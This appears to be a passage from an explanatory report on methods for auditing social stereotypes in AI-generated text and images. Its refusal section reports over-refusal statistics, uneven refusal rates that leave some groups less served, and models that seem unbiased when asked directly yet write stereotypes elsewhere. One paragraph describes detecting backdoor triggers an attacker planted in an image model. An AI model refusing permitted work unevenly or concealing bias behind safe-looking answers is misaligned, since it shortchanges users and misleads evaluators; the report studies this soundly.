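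Researchers have begun to use sparse autoencoders in this way. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines a search over many features with statistical tests of its findings. It also describes work by Nick Jiang and colleagues, who use such features to analyse datasets relevant to the behaviour of language models. *Position* (2025) argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, but cites studies where they gave disappointing results on other tasks, including one where simple baselines did better. This suggests using sparse autoencoders to generate ideas about possible patterns, then measuring those patterns with a simpler method.

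There is still little evidence on how well this search finds stereotypes. The applications to news topics and AI-written text show that features can be readable, but not that they separate, for example, praise for kindness from praise for skill. A person also has to name each feature after reading the passages that activate it, and the name may be too broad or wrong. If the autoencoder has no feature for a pattern, this search can't find it.

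### What each method can find

| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise mutual information | words that appear almost only for one group | small shifts in common words |
| Log-odds with a prior | distinctive words and shifts in common ones | one idea expressed in many different ways |
| Extracting facts, as in StereoTales | jobs, incomes and other facts, however worded | tone, and anything outside the chosen attributes |
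| Proposing and testing hypotheses | themes, emphasis and tone | patterns that rarely show in a small sample |
| Sparse autoencoders | recurring ideas in varied wording | ideas without a feature of their own |

When the answers about one group leave something out, these comparisons show it as more common in the answers about other groups. The auditor should therefore read both ends of every ranking. If "spanner" is unusually rare in the older man's profiles, that may be as informative as the frequency of "kind". Detecting homogeneity bias still requires the separate measure of similarity between texts, because each missing hobby may be too rare to stand out in a ranking.

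Before anyone reads the profiles, the team sets aside 500 of the 1,000 scenes, half from each image-editing model, for later tests. It searches the other 500 with the log-odds method, applied to single words and phrases of up to three words, and with a language model that proposes differences. It chooses these two methods because neither needs a list of attributes and they cover different kinds of pattern.

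Suppose "neighbour" and "patient" rank high for the older white man and "expert" ranks low. Separately, the language model generates the hypothesis that his profiles praise him more for helping people than for solving problems. The team combines these leads into one candidate pattern and writes a definition that a reader could apply to any profile: the text praises the person for helping others and doesn't mention skill at the task in the photo.

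## Finding unlisted patterns in generated images

An auditor can count the words in a written profile, but has to choose what to record about a generated picture, for example the objects in view, the setting or the perceived gender of the person. Prompts that name a group, such as "a woman holding an item", show what the model adds to pictures of that group, while prompts that name no group, such as "a person holding an umbrella", show whom the model draws by default.

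### Objects, settings and roles

Paired prompts are a simple way to find objects that a model associates with one gender. *Analysing Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models using Object Detection* (2023) gave Stable Diffusion prompts that specified a man or a woman but left the object vague, then ran an object detector on the images. Prompts about men more often produced ties, knives, trucks, baseball bats and bicycles, while prompts about women more often produced handbags, umbrellas, bowls, bottles and cups. This method can find associations that researchers didn't anticipate, but only among the kinds of object the detector was trained to recognize. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) also found that gender bias extends beyond the person to the whole image.

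In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) instead used 3,217 prompts that mentioned no gender and described everyday activities, objects and settings as well as jobs. They generated 200 images per prompt with each of five models, about 3.2 million images in total. They used software to classify the perceived gender of the people shown, and discarded images that showed nobody or people of different genders, which left 2,293,295. They then grouped prompts with similar meanings and calculated the share of women and men for each prompt.

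Women appeared mainly in scenes of care and contact with other people, and men in technical work and physical labour. The models also reproduced traditional household roles and showed too few women in activities involving money. The filtering probably hid some of the pattern, because it would have removed any picture showing two genders, such as one of a woman cooking while a man reads the newspaper.

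*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that two newer commercial models, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, still overwhelmingly drew white, light-skinned people in response to neutral prompts, but differed sharply in which gender they drew. Cosmetic styling also changed the measured skin tone, particularly in pictures of women, so an auditor who compares skin tone across genders may partly be measuring make-up.

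Bias can also vary with the kind of picture requested. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), the bias score of Google's Nano Banana 2 with English prompts was 17.4 percentage points higher for storyboards than for photos, and 27.5 points higher for comics. Korean prompts generally led to more stereotyped pictures than English ones. Two older open models, FLUX-1-Dev and SDXL, scored close to zero, but largely because they followed instructions poorly.

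Statistics like these can be hard for non-specialists to picture. *GLEaN* (2026) blends more than 1,000 images from a single prompt into one face, so people can compare "a refugee" with "a banker" at a glance. The blend leaves out objects and surroundings, and it can't show whether the original faces were varied or nearly identical.

### Who is helping whom

Some stereotypes depend on how a picture arranges people from two groups. Researchers from the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp and the University of Oxford tried to reverse the "white saviour" image, in which white people rescue suffering Black people. They used Midjourney 5.1, according to the Institute's *Perpetuating Prejudice*. In one prompt, they requested a photojournalism-style picture of a Black African doctor helping poor and sick white children. Oxford's Ethox Centre reports that the picture showed a white doctor helping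 Black African children. The team generated hundreds of images that repeated the tropes it was trying to avoid.

Midjourney could also add things that weren't in the prompt. *The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024) shows Midjourney's response to the prompt "doctors help children in Africa", in which the doctor supervising the children is an elephant.

An object detector would have found the elephant, but a count of Black and white people would have missed the reversed roles, because both groups appear in the picture either way. The auditor has to record who is doing what to whom. Midjourney 5.1 is long out of date, but *IMPLICIT-Bench*'s 2026 results on requests that contradict a stereotype show that defaults are still hard to override.

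### Characters who never appear

Absences can be harder to notice than unwanted objects. A study by Melanie Walsh and her students at the University of Washington illustrates how complete an absence can be, although it examined only text. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes how six language models continued a story about a talking animal that had to go somewhere. The researchers used seven animals and four settings.

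Across 23,800 responses, 57% of the characters were neutral or had no gender, 41% were male and 2% were female. Cats were female most often, at 7%. An auditor looking for stereotyped roles among female animals would have found hardly any female animals to examine. Comparing one animal with another wouldn't have helped much, since females were rare for all of them. The lack of females becomes clear in comparison with an outside reference, such as the 300 popular children's books Walsh had examined earlier, in which cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female than male.

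Tools such as Google's Gemini Storybook now illustrate stories of this kind. The pictures need a separate test, because a drawing might make a bear look male even when the text gives it no gender.

### Asking a language model what to look for

The studies of objects and gender each depended on a list, either of things the detector could name or of groups the researchers chose. OpenBias, which D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a language model write the list. It works in four steps:

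1. The language model reads a set of captions and proposes possible biases for each. For "a person mending a bicycle", it might propose gender, age and location, each with a question and a fixed set of answers.
2. The text-to-image model generates pictures from the captions.
3. A vision-language model answers the questions about every picture.
4. The software combines the answers from related pictures. If 18 of 20 people look male, for instance, gender becomes a candidate bias.

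In the first step, the language model sees only the caption, so it can propose questions that don't suit the pictures. *MINETHEGAP* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. For a caption about a person holding a hotdog with onions, OpenBias proposed questions about the person's gender, age and activity, but the generated pictures had no person in them. For a caption about someone in purple and black striped socks, it asked only about the colour of the socks and missed that the pictures showed nothing else. Cohen and colleagues chose these examples to promote a rival method, so the examples don't show how often such failures happen.

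An alternative is to start from the pictures. Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, give a few generated pictures to a vision-language model, which names attributes that seem unusually common. If an attribute $a$ appears in a share $f(a)$ of the pictures for a prompt and its expected share is $e(a)$, its severity is

$$\text{Severity}(a)=f(a)-e(a)$$

An attribute is kept only if its severity is above 0.6 and it appears at least three times. For example, if 30% of scientists were expected to wear glasses, glasses would have to appear in more than 90% of the pictures to pass the severity threshold.

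Such a high threshold suits their goal of finding associations that somebody has deliberately planted in a model. In one example, an attacker trains a model to draw a bald man with a red tie whenever a prompt contains both "president" and "writing". Cai and colleagues detected such patterns with 91.6% accuracy in a benchmark of 17 attacks. Most subtle stereotypes are much weaker than these planted associations. If hats appeared in 60% of one group's pictures and 40% of another's, the method would probably miss them.

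### Evolving prompts

OpenBias and AutoDebias both need someone to supply the prompts, and a bias may appear only with prompts that nobody thought of. Cohen and colleagues' method, MineTheGap, searches for the prompts too. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates from each round, alters them to make new ones and repeats the process. With the settings in their experiments, a round works like this:

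1. A small language model, Llama 3.1, writes 15 short and varied prompts.
2. For each prompt, the text-to-image model generates 15 pictures. The language model also writes 15 variations that fill in details the prompt leaves open.
3. A bias score measures how well the pictures cover the variations.
4. The software selects the five prompts with the most biased scores, and the language model turns each into two related prompts. "A doctor" might become "a nurse" and "a dentist". Five new random prompts bring the total back to 15, which keeps the search from settling too early on one subject.

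The software keeps a separate record of the most biased prompts its search has found so far. A run of 25 rounds would need 5,625 pictures.

To calculate the score, MineTheGap uses CLIP to measure the similarity $S_{i,j}$ between text variation $i$ and picture $j$. It then finds the best match for every text and for every picture. A text with a poor best match describes something that the model failed to draw. A picture with a poor best match shows something that none of the variations anticipated. Let $r_i$ be the similarity of text $i$ to its best-matching picture, $c_j$ the similarity of picture $j$ to its best-matching text, and $\bar S$ the mean of all the similarities. If $Q_\alpha$ stands for a low percentile, the score is

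$$\text{bias}=\frac{Q_\alpha(r)+Q_\alpha(c)}{2\,\bar S}$$

A lower score means more bias. The denominator allows for the fact that some subjects match their descriptions more closely than others do.

Suppose the prompt is "a person mending a bicycle" and a model draws three pictures, all of young men in workshops. The language model has written three variations. With so few values, $Q_\alpha$ can be the minimum.

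| Variation | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| young man in a workshop | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| old woman in a kitchen | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| girl at the roadside | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| **Best match** | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.33 | |

The lowest best match is 0.22 among the texts and 0.31 among the pictures, and their average is 0.265. The mean of all nine similarities is about 0.247, so the score is 0.265/0.247, or about 1.07.

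Now suppose another model draws one picture for each variation:

| Variation | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| young man in a workshop | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| old woman in a kitchen | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| girl at the roadside | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| **Best match** | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.33 | |

The overall mean is the same, but the lowest best match is now 0.31 for both texts and pictures. The score rises to about 1.26, which correctly marks the second model as less biased for this prompt. The table also explains the first model's result by showing that the old woman and the girl are the variations without a good match.

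In practice the scores are much closer together. The best runs ended with prompts that scored about 1.01 to 1.02, so an auditor should use the score to rank prompts, not to measure the size of a bias.

### How well the score works

Cohen and colleagues tested the score on pictures of people in 40 occupations, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated. They ranked the occupations by bias score and compared this with a ranking by gender imbalance in US employment statistics. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such orders agree. If $d_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of occupation $k$, and there are $n$ occupations with no ties, it is

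$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. MineTheGap scored 0.72, and OpenBias scored 0.64. Air-conditioning installer came first in both of MineTheGap's rankings, so $d$, the difference between its two ranks, is 0. Therapist ranked 19th for imbalance in employment but 34th for bias in the pictures, so its $d$ is 15.

This test was easier than an open search. The researchers specified the 15 variations for each occupation as combinations of gender and race, so the language model didn't have to supply gender as a category. The comparison also assumes that jobs with a larger gender imbalance produce more gender-imbalanced pictures, which is reasonable on average but may not hold for every job.

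In a second check, participants compared pictures from a prompt that the search had found with pictures from a random prompt, and chose the set that looked less biased. Each of the 40 comparisons had 30 responses. Most people judged the search prompt's pictures less biased in only four comparisons. The difference in scores correlated well (0.71) with the share of people who chose each set.

The third check was technical. Many text-to-image models use "classifier-free guidance", in which the model makes one prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_p$, and one without it, $\epsilon_0$, at each denoising step. It then combines them as

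$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_p-w\,\epsilon_0$$

A larger guidance scale $w$ makes images follow the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. As expected, raising it gave more biased scores in three versions of Stable Diffusion. An audit should therefore use the product's own guidance setting, or it may find more or less bias than users encounter.

MineTheGap mostly found patterns unrelated to stereotypes about people. For example, FLUX.1 Schnell always put a dog on grass, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 always drew violets in close-up. Models failed to draw variations in setting more often than any other kind. When Cohen and colleagues restricted the search to prompts about people, with variations in gender, race and age, it found firefighters who were all men and toddlers who were all white with light-coloured hair. An auditor looking for stereotypes needs this restriction, even though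 it makes the search less open-ended.

### Steering a prompt word by word

A prompt can name no group and still tilt the picture towards one through a detail such as a facial expression. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, designed Bias-Guided Prompt Search to find such details. A language model writes a prompt one token at a time, under instructions not to mention the person's gender or race. At each step, the software considers 100 possible continuations and keeps the ten with the best combined score:

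$$J(a,s)=\log P(s)+\lambda\log\left(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}P(A=a\mid x_i,s)\right)$$

$P(s)$ is the probability the language model assigns to the text $s$, and $a$ is the group the auditor wants the images to show, such as men. The sum estimates how often the text would produce images of that group, averaged over $K$ random starting points $x_i$. A simple classifier makes the estimate from the image generator's internal activations, so the search doesn't have to finish generating every image.

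The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours a lopsided result over natural wording. Suppose one text has a probability of 0.02 and would produce images of men 60% of the time, while another has a probability of 0.01 and would produce them 90% of the time. With natural logarithms and $\lambda=1$, the scores are −4.42 and −4.71, so the more natural text scores higher. With $\lambda=10$, they are −9.02 and −5.66, so the more biased text scores higher. Without the first term, which rewards natural wording, the search could produce gibberish. An older method that optimised tokens directly produced prompts such as "nurse kerala matplotlib tbody".

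Plitsis and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on two versions that other researchers had debiased, one by fine-tuning and one with DiffLens, which adjusts the model's activations while it generates a picture. The table compares the search with three simpler sources of prompts. For the last two rows, they used separate prompts for men and women.

| Prompts | Men: original | Men: fine-tuned | Men: DiffLens | Women: original | Women: fine-tuned | Women: DiffLens |
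|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations chosen by people | 53% | 49% | 31% | 47% | 51% | 69% |
| Ordinary language model | 69% | 59% | 44% | 27% | 36% | 56% |
| Language model asked for subtle bias | 85% | 73% | 46% | 46% | 41% | 65% |
| Bias-Guided Prompt Search ($\lambda=100$) | 91% | 76% | 67% | 66% | 42% | 71% |

In the first row, the original model's average of 53% men is misleadingly close to even. Plitsis and colleagues explain that prompts with mostly male results and prompts with mostly female results cancelled each other out. Fine-tuning made the results for these occupations more even, but new prompts could still produce 76% men.

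In the fine-tuned model, asking a language model for subtly biased prompts produced 73% men when the target was men and 41% women when the target was women, almost the same as the search. The search was clearly better at finding prompts that produced men with DiffLens and women with the original model. Its results for race were weaker. When it looked for prompts that would make the fine-tuned model draw white people, it reached 40%, below the 48% that ordinary prompts produced.

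### Small details that shift the picture

According to the paper's introduction, adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. The average effect across all the prompts about scientists was smaller, from 69% men with an ordinary language model to 83% with the search. For artists, adding "focusing intently" raised the share of men from 58% to 79%, while "ethereally beautiful" gave 84% women.

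To find which words mattered, Plitsis and colleagues compared prompts with and without each word. If $p_w$ is the average share of men for prompts that contain $w$ and $p_{\bar w}$ is the average for the others, the effect is

$$\delta_w=p_w-p_{\bar w}$$

Words such as "computer", "saxophone" and "thoughtful" were associated with men, and "library", "garden" and "cozy" with women. However, a word's $\delta_w$ may reflect the other words in its prompts. For example, "saxophone" tends to appear in prompts about jazz musicians, so $\delta_w$ can't separate the effect of the instrument from that of the job.

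In one pair of published examples, a prompt described a medical professional in a modern hospital with a lab coat and a stethoscope, and 67% of its pictures showed men. A prompt with a clipboard in place of the stethoscope gave 70% women. People are unlikely to put this kind of association on a list of stereotypes to check. However, each percentage comes from at most ten pictures, and even if a prompt produced women and men equally often, about one in 18 sets of ten pictures would contain eight or more men. The clipboard is worth testing with several hundred pictures before anyone draws a conclusion.

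Some of the prompts also revealed the person's gender when they should have been neutral. The team used a language model to remove these, which made up between 10% and 22% of the prompts in the strongest searches, but a few of the published examples still reveal gender. One refers to a doctor and "her patient's well-being", and another mentions a cat sitting on someone's breasts.

The search also worked for prompts about activities, objects and places. For ordinary prompts about activities, 35% of pictures showed men and 35% showed women, and the rest presumably had no face that the classifier could label. When the search targeted women, their share rose to 52%, but the share of men also rose, to 48%, so much of the increase must come from prompts that made faces visible. The result was clearer when the search targeted men, with 73% of pictures showing men and 7% showing women.

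On newer models, asking a language model for subtly biased prompts sometimes worked better than searching for them. The language model's prompts produced 81% men in Flux and 79% in Stable Diffusion 3.5, while the best searches reached 68% and 71%. To save computing time, Plitsis and colleagues used one random starting point in these tests instead of ten, so the search may have relied on poor estimates. Still, an auditor has little reason to try the search until the simple request has failed to find anything.

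### Access to the model

Plitsis and colleagues' method needs the generator's internal activations and a classifier trained on them, which usually limits it to open models or to auditors inside the company that made the model. One prompt takes about 2.4 minutes on a high-end H100 chip, so 100 prompts take roughly four hours. The other methods need only the finished images, so an outsider could use them on a commercial service.

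| Method | Access needed | Source of the expected variety |
|---|---|---|
| Paired prompts with an object detector | pictures | the other prompt in the pair |
| OpenBias | pictures | answers that a language model lists |
| AutoDebias | a few pictures | an expected share for each attribute |
| MineTheGap | thousands of pictures | variations that a language model writes |
| Bias-Guided Prompt Search | internal activations | none; the auditor chooses a group to produce |

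An auditor without internal access could search an open model for prompts that produce biased images, then try them on a closed one. Cohen and colleagues found some support for this when they exchanged prompts among four open models. Each model's results were most biased on the prompts found for it, but prompts found for the other models also gave fairly biased results. Commercial services also refuse some requests, which leaves the search with no image to score. In the tests for *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests.

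### Who decides how varied the pictures should be

MineTheGap compares generated images with a list of expected variations written by a language model, and the choices on that list can be odd. For "a photo of a doctor", one published set of 15 variations includes a male doctor and a female doctor, while the rest concern details such as a quiet office, a stethoscope or a patient's chart. None mentions race or age, so a generator that drew only young white doctors might get a good score. Because $Q_\alpha$ is set so that the score uses the fourth-lowest best match, the female doctor can also be entirely missing from the pictures with little effect on the score if the other variations fit well.

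The language model can also generate variations that contradict the prompt. Its variations on "a landmark in daylight" include a cityscape in artificial light. A generator that follows the prompt will fail to match this variation, which lowers its score. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may be biased and that CLIP can compare only the features it is sensitive to.

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by writing the variations by hand, as the researchers in effect did for their test on occupations. That requires deciding which groups should appear and how often, and whether to expect equal shares or the shares found in real life. With Bias-Guided Prompt Search, this decision can wait until after the search, because the method only looks for the most lopsided result, but someone must still decide whether, for example, 83% men is too many for a prompt about a scientist.

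Suppose the assistant in the hypothetical audit could also illustrate its profiles. The team could turn the 1,000 scenes into prompts such as "a person mending a bicycle" and write ten versions of each that name the groups. The neutral prompts would show whom the assistant draws by default, and the others would show what it adds for each group. A vision-language model could list the objects, the setting and who is doing what in every picture, and the team could compare the lists using the same log-odds method as for the profiles. If a grandchild stood watching in 140 of the older man's 1,000 pictures and a child in 30 of the younger man's, the team would add this difference to its candidates and test it on a new set of pictures.

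## Models that refuse or give neutral answers

The methods described so far all compare one set of outputs with another, so they work only when the model answers. Many models now decline questions about the people in a picture, or reply in terms that would fit anyone. One reason is safety training, in which developers reward a model for giving acceptable answers and for refusing improper requests. A refusal is often the best reply to a question about a stranger's character, but it reveals little about what the model will write when a user asks for a profile or a story.

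### How often models refuse

*Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) sampled 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks. ModSCAN and PAIRS use the paired faces and matched scenes described earlier. SB-Bench contains questions about which of several people in a photo fits a trait, such as being more intelligent, and VLA-gender tests for gender bias. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

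| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-Bench | 83 | 100 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| ModSCAN | 49 | 98 | 61 | 94 | 63 |
| VLA-gender | 97 | 98 | 86 | 90 | 71 |
| PAIRS | 52 | 81 | 41 | 35 | 61 |

Human annotators counted any answer that couldn't be used to compare groups as a refusal, including "Unsure". "Unsure" is the right answer to a question about which stranger is more intelligent, so a model that answered every such question correctly would have a 100% refusal rate. The table doesn't show how many refusals come from safety training and how many from sound judgement. Either way, an auditor has fewer answers to compare. GPT-5 gave usable answers to about half of the ModSCAN prompts and only 3% of the VLA-gender prompts.

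Some studies, including VisBias, score a refusal as an unbiased answer. *Silenced Biases* argues that this creates a false sense of fairness, because safety training can hide unfair preferences that a model still encodes. GPT-4o's results in VisBias fit that argument, since it refused the direct questions but still wrote stereotyped descriptions. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in text-only models. Models with this kind of training looked unbiased when questioned directly but often produced stereotypes in word-association tasks, and the training had made the stereotyping in those tasks worse.

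### Refusals that fall on one group

Models can also refuse more often for some groups than for others. When asked for five keywords about a person's characteristics, GPT-4o refused 4% to 6% of requests about obese people, about five times its rate for other groups. Howard and colleagues could not establish why because the model is proprietary, but they suggest that a filter may have blocked toxic text after the model produced it.

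Unequal refusal rates are a finding in themselves. An assistant that refuses 5% of requests for one group and 1% for another is less useful to the first group, whatever the missing answers would have contained.

They also distort the other comparisons, though an auditor can work out by how much. Suppose the assistant in the hypothetical audit refuses to profile the older white man in 50 of the 1,000 scenes and the younger white man in 10. Words for kindness appear in 180 of the profiles it does write for the older man and 120 of those for the younger. If a group has $n$ scenes, $r$ refusals and $x$ profiles with such words, the rate without refusals would have been somewhere in this range:

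$$\frac{x}{n}\;\le\;\text{rate}\;\le\;\frac{x+r}{n}$$

That gives 18% to 23% for the older man and 12% to 13% for the younger, so the gap is between 5 and 11 percentage points. Refusal rates like those in the table make the ranges too wide to compare. With 900 refusals and 18 kind profiles among the remaining 100, the same calculation puts the true rate anywhere from 1.8% to 91.8%.

Bland answers are harder to count because they look like ordinary output. "A person is mending a bicycle" meets the request for a profile but attributes no trait to anyone. If 70 of the older man's profiles were like this and 20 of the younger man's were, "expert" would appear less often for the older man partly because fewer of his profiles attributed any trait to him. To account for this, an auditor can define bland answers and report their rate for each group next to the refusal rate.

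### Asking for something unrelated to the photo

Hirota and colleagues avoid refusals by using person-irrelevant prompts. The user attaches a photo as a picture of themselves, then asks for something whose proper answer does not depend on the person shown. The photos come from FairFace, a collection of faces labeled with two genders and seven racial groups. When the researchers compared women with men, they gave both sets of photos the same mix of races and ages.

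Twenty models did three tasks:

1. In the story task, the user mentions the attached photo and asks for a short story about an imaginary person. The story has to specify the character's job, education, favourite subject, economic and family situation and personality, as well as gender, race and age. Each model wrote stories for 500 photos per group.
2. In the explanation task, the user asks the model to teach them about a term, such as entropy in physics, in three to five sentences. With 120 terms from six fields and 100 photos per group, each model wrote 12,000 explanations per group.
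3. In the exam task, the model answers multiple-choice questions, 100 in each of six college subjects, from a widely used test called MMLU.

The five models in the refusal table refused none of the prompts sampled from these tasks. A language model, Qwen3-32B, then extracted the characters' attributes from the stories and picked the most technical explanation of each term, without any information about the users. In a check of 100 pairs of explanations, it made the same choice as human readers 97 times.

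The method assumes that an unbiased model's answers would be statistically independent of the user's group, except in the demographic details of characters. A model may give a female user a heroine, for example, so the scores leave out the characters' own gender, race and age. The method counts other ways of adapting to a user as bias, which is open to dispute.

### Total variation distance

The score for all three tasks is the total variation distance, which measures how far the actual split between groups is from an even one. Take one job that appears in the stories. If there are $k$ groups and $P(a)$ is the share of the job's appearances that fall in stories for group $a$, then

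$$\text{TVD}=\frac12\sum_{a}\left|P(a)-\frac1k\right|$$

Hirota and colleagues divide this by its largest possible value, $1-1/k$, and multiply by 100. An even split scores 0, and a job that appears for only one group scores 100.

If a model makes the character an engineer in 60 stories for men and 40 for women, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. Each differs from 0.5 by 0.1, so the distance is half of 0.2, or 0.1. The largest possible distance with two groups is 0.5, and 0.1 is 20% of that, so the score is 20. With two groups, the score can also be calculated by dividing the difference between the counts by their sum, here 20/100, or 20%.

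The story score is an average over all the jobs, subjects, personality traits and so on. For explanations, $P(a)$ is the share of comparisons in which group $a$ got the most technical text. For exams, it is the group's share of the correct answers. The next table gives scores for six of the models.

| Model | Stories: gender | Stories: race | Explanations: gender | Explanations: race | Exams: gender | Exams: race |
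|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 | 17.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 21.2 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.6 | 23.7 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| InternVL3-14B | 37.6 | 24.5 | 14.4 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.0 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Averaged over gender and race, the four commercial models scored better than the 16 open ones on stories (19.0 against 29.3) and exams (0.9 against 1.7), but almost the same on explanations. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that monitoring and updates after release may explain the commercial models' advantage. Safety training alone doesn't seem to explain it, since Gemma 3 had such training and often scored worse than models whose developers report none.

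They also conclude that bias increases as tasks become more open-ended. The scores don't quite support this, because they measure different things in each task. Accuracies of 82% for men and 78% for women would give a score of only 2.5, though that gap would be serious in an exam. A job that appears in a single story scores 100 whoever the user is, so chance alone pushes up the story scores.

### Nurses, mechanics and simpler explanations

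The stories contain familiar stereotypes. Users who looked male tended to get characters such as mechanics, while those who looked female tended to get characters such as nurses. In one pair of stories by GPT-4o, the character was middle-class for a white user and poor for a Black user. Jobs had some of the highest scores. GPT-5 scored 18.9 for jobs and gender, which corresponds to an average split of about 59% to 41%. InternVL3.5-14B scored 71.7, or about 86% to 14%.

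One possible explanation for these results is that the model writes heroines for female users, which the method allows, and then gives those heroines stereotyped jobs. The photo would then have affected only the character's gender, and the stereotype would be about fictional women rather than the user. Leaving the character's gender out of the score does not remove this effect. An auditor could test for it by comparing only stories with female characters and checking whether the jobs still differ between male and female users.

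The explanation task has no characters, so it tests more directly how a model treats its user. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations of some computer-science terms contained more jargon for men and white users than for women and Southeast Asian users. In another pair, the explanation of a mathematical term for the man included an equation, while the one for the woman did not. The prompt asked for an explanation "so that I can understand", which invites a model to guess the user's level, and the only clue it had was the user's face.

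Hirota and colleagues report that men got the harder explanation 90% of the time in computer science, and that white users got the most technical one in 27.1% of cases and Southeast Asian users in 6.8%. The 90% can't be a share of individual comparisons in any of the 20 models, because that would give a score of 80, and the highest score for computer science is 17.5. The figures for race are also too large to fit the racial scores. Perhaps both sets of figures count the terms on which a group came out ahead. The differences within single models are smaller. The largest, InternVL3-14B's 27.7 for gender in physics, corresponds to a split of 64% to 36%, and GPT-5's 8.3 in the same subject to 54% to 46%.

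### One task does not predict another

A model that does well on one task may do badly on another. Across the models, correlations between the tasks ranged from −0.11 to 0.21. InternVL3.5-14B had the highest gender score for stories and one of the lowest for explanations. Twenty models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but an auditor who tests only exam questions has no grounds for assuming that the stories are fine.

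Gender and racial bias within the same task were correlated, at 0.49 for stories, 0.60 for explanations and 0.93 for exams. Inconsistent answers may explain the high correlation for exams. A model that answers the same question inconsistently will show larger gaps between any two groups, and the weaker models had higher bias scores on exams.

In one of two smaller experiments, telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B not to judge people by their physical characteristics lowered its gender score for stories only from 27.3 to 25.2. In the other, Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only relative, scored 21.4 when the user stated their gender in words. The researchers infer that photos bring out more bias than words do. Kamruzzaman and Kim found the opposite when models rated the offensiveness of remarks, so the effect may depend on the task. The Qwen comparison also used a different model for each type of cue.

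The researchers tested no Gemini model and no open model with more than 38 billion parameters. GPT-5, the newest of the four commercial models they tested, dates from 2025, so its successors and later Claude models may score differently. The study also left out age, because simplifying an explanation for a child is reasonable.

### Neutral answers and male guesses

Some models answer questions about people but avoid saying anything that could reveal a stereotype. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, by Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, examines what happens when such a model must give a definite answer. The researchers generated pictures of people in 15 occupations with their faces hidden, and a human annotator discarded any that still revealed the person's gender. They gave the remaining pictures to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

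When asked what the person was doing, three of the models rarely mentioned a gender. The fourth, LLaVA, mentioned one in a minority of its answers, usually male. The researchers then asked each model to guess whether the person was male or female. The table shows the percentage of male guesses alongside the share of women in each occupation in the United States.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
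|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Florist | 66% | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Cleaner | 86% | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87% | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

These models seem to default to treating people as male unless something strongly suggests otherwise. A model that only repeated occupational stereotypes would have called the hairdressers women. An auditor who read only the neutral descriptions would have missed this default.

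### Reading the association inside the model

The researchers then measured whether the models associated each picture with women or men internally. A model passes its tokens, including the vision tokens for patches of the image, through a stack of layers, and each layer revises their numbers. The measure, called the Latent Association Leaning Score, works like this:

1. Make one list of 21 words associated with women, such as "mother" and "she", and another of 21 words associated with men. Convert the words into the model's own numbers for text.
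2. Take the numbers for one image patch at one layer and convert them into the same space as the words.
3. Find the 20 words closest to the patch. Count each female word as +1 and each male word as −1, and take the average.

If $g_i$ is the value of the $i$-th closest word, the score of patch $t$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$\text{LALS}(t,\ell)=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} g_i$$

With 14 female words and 6 male ones, the score is (14 − 6)/20, or 0.4. The score for the whole picture is the average over the 5% of patches that lean most strongly in either direction.

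Several checks suggest that the measure detects something real. Its scores averaged 0.001 on pictures without people. In a picture of a man and a woman in a kitchen, the patches showing the man scored as male and those showing the woman scored as female. Shuffling the words' gender labels removed 98% of the signal. On ambiguous pictures, the measure correlated only moderately (0.52) with a separate classifier trained on pictures of visibly male and female people.

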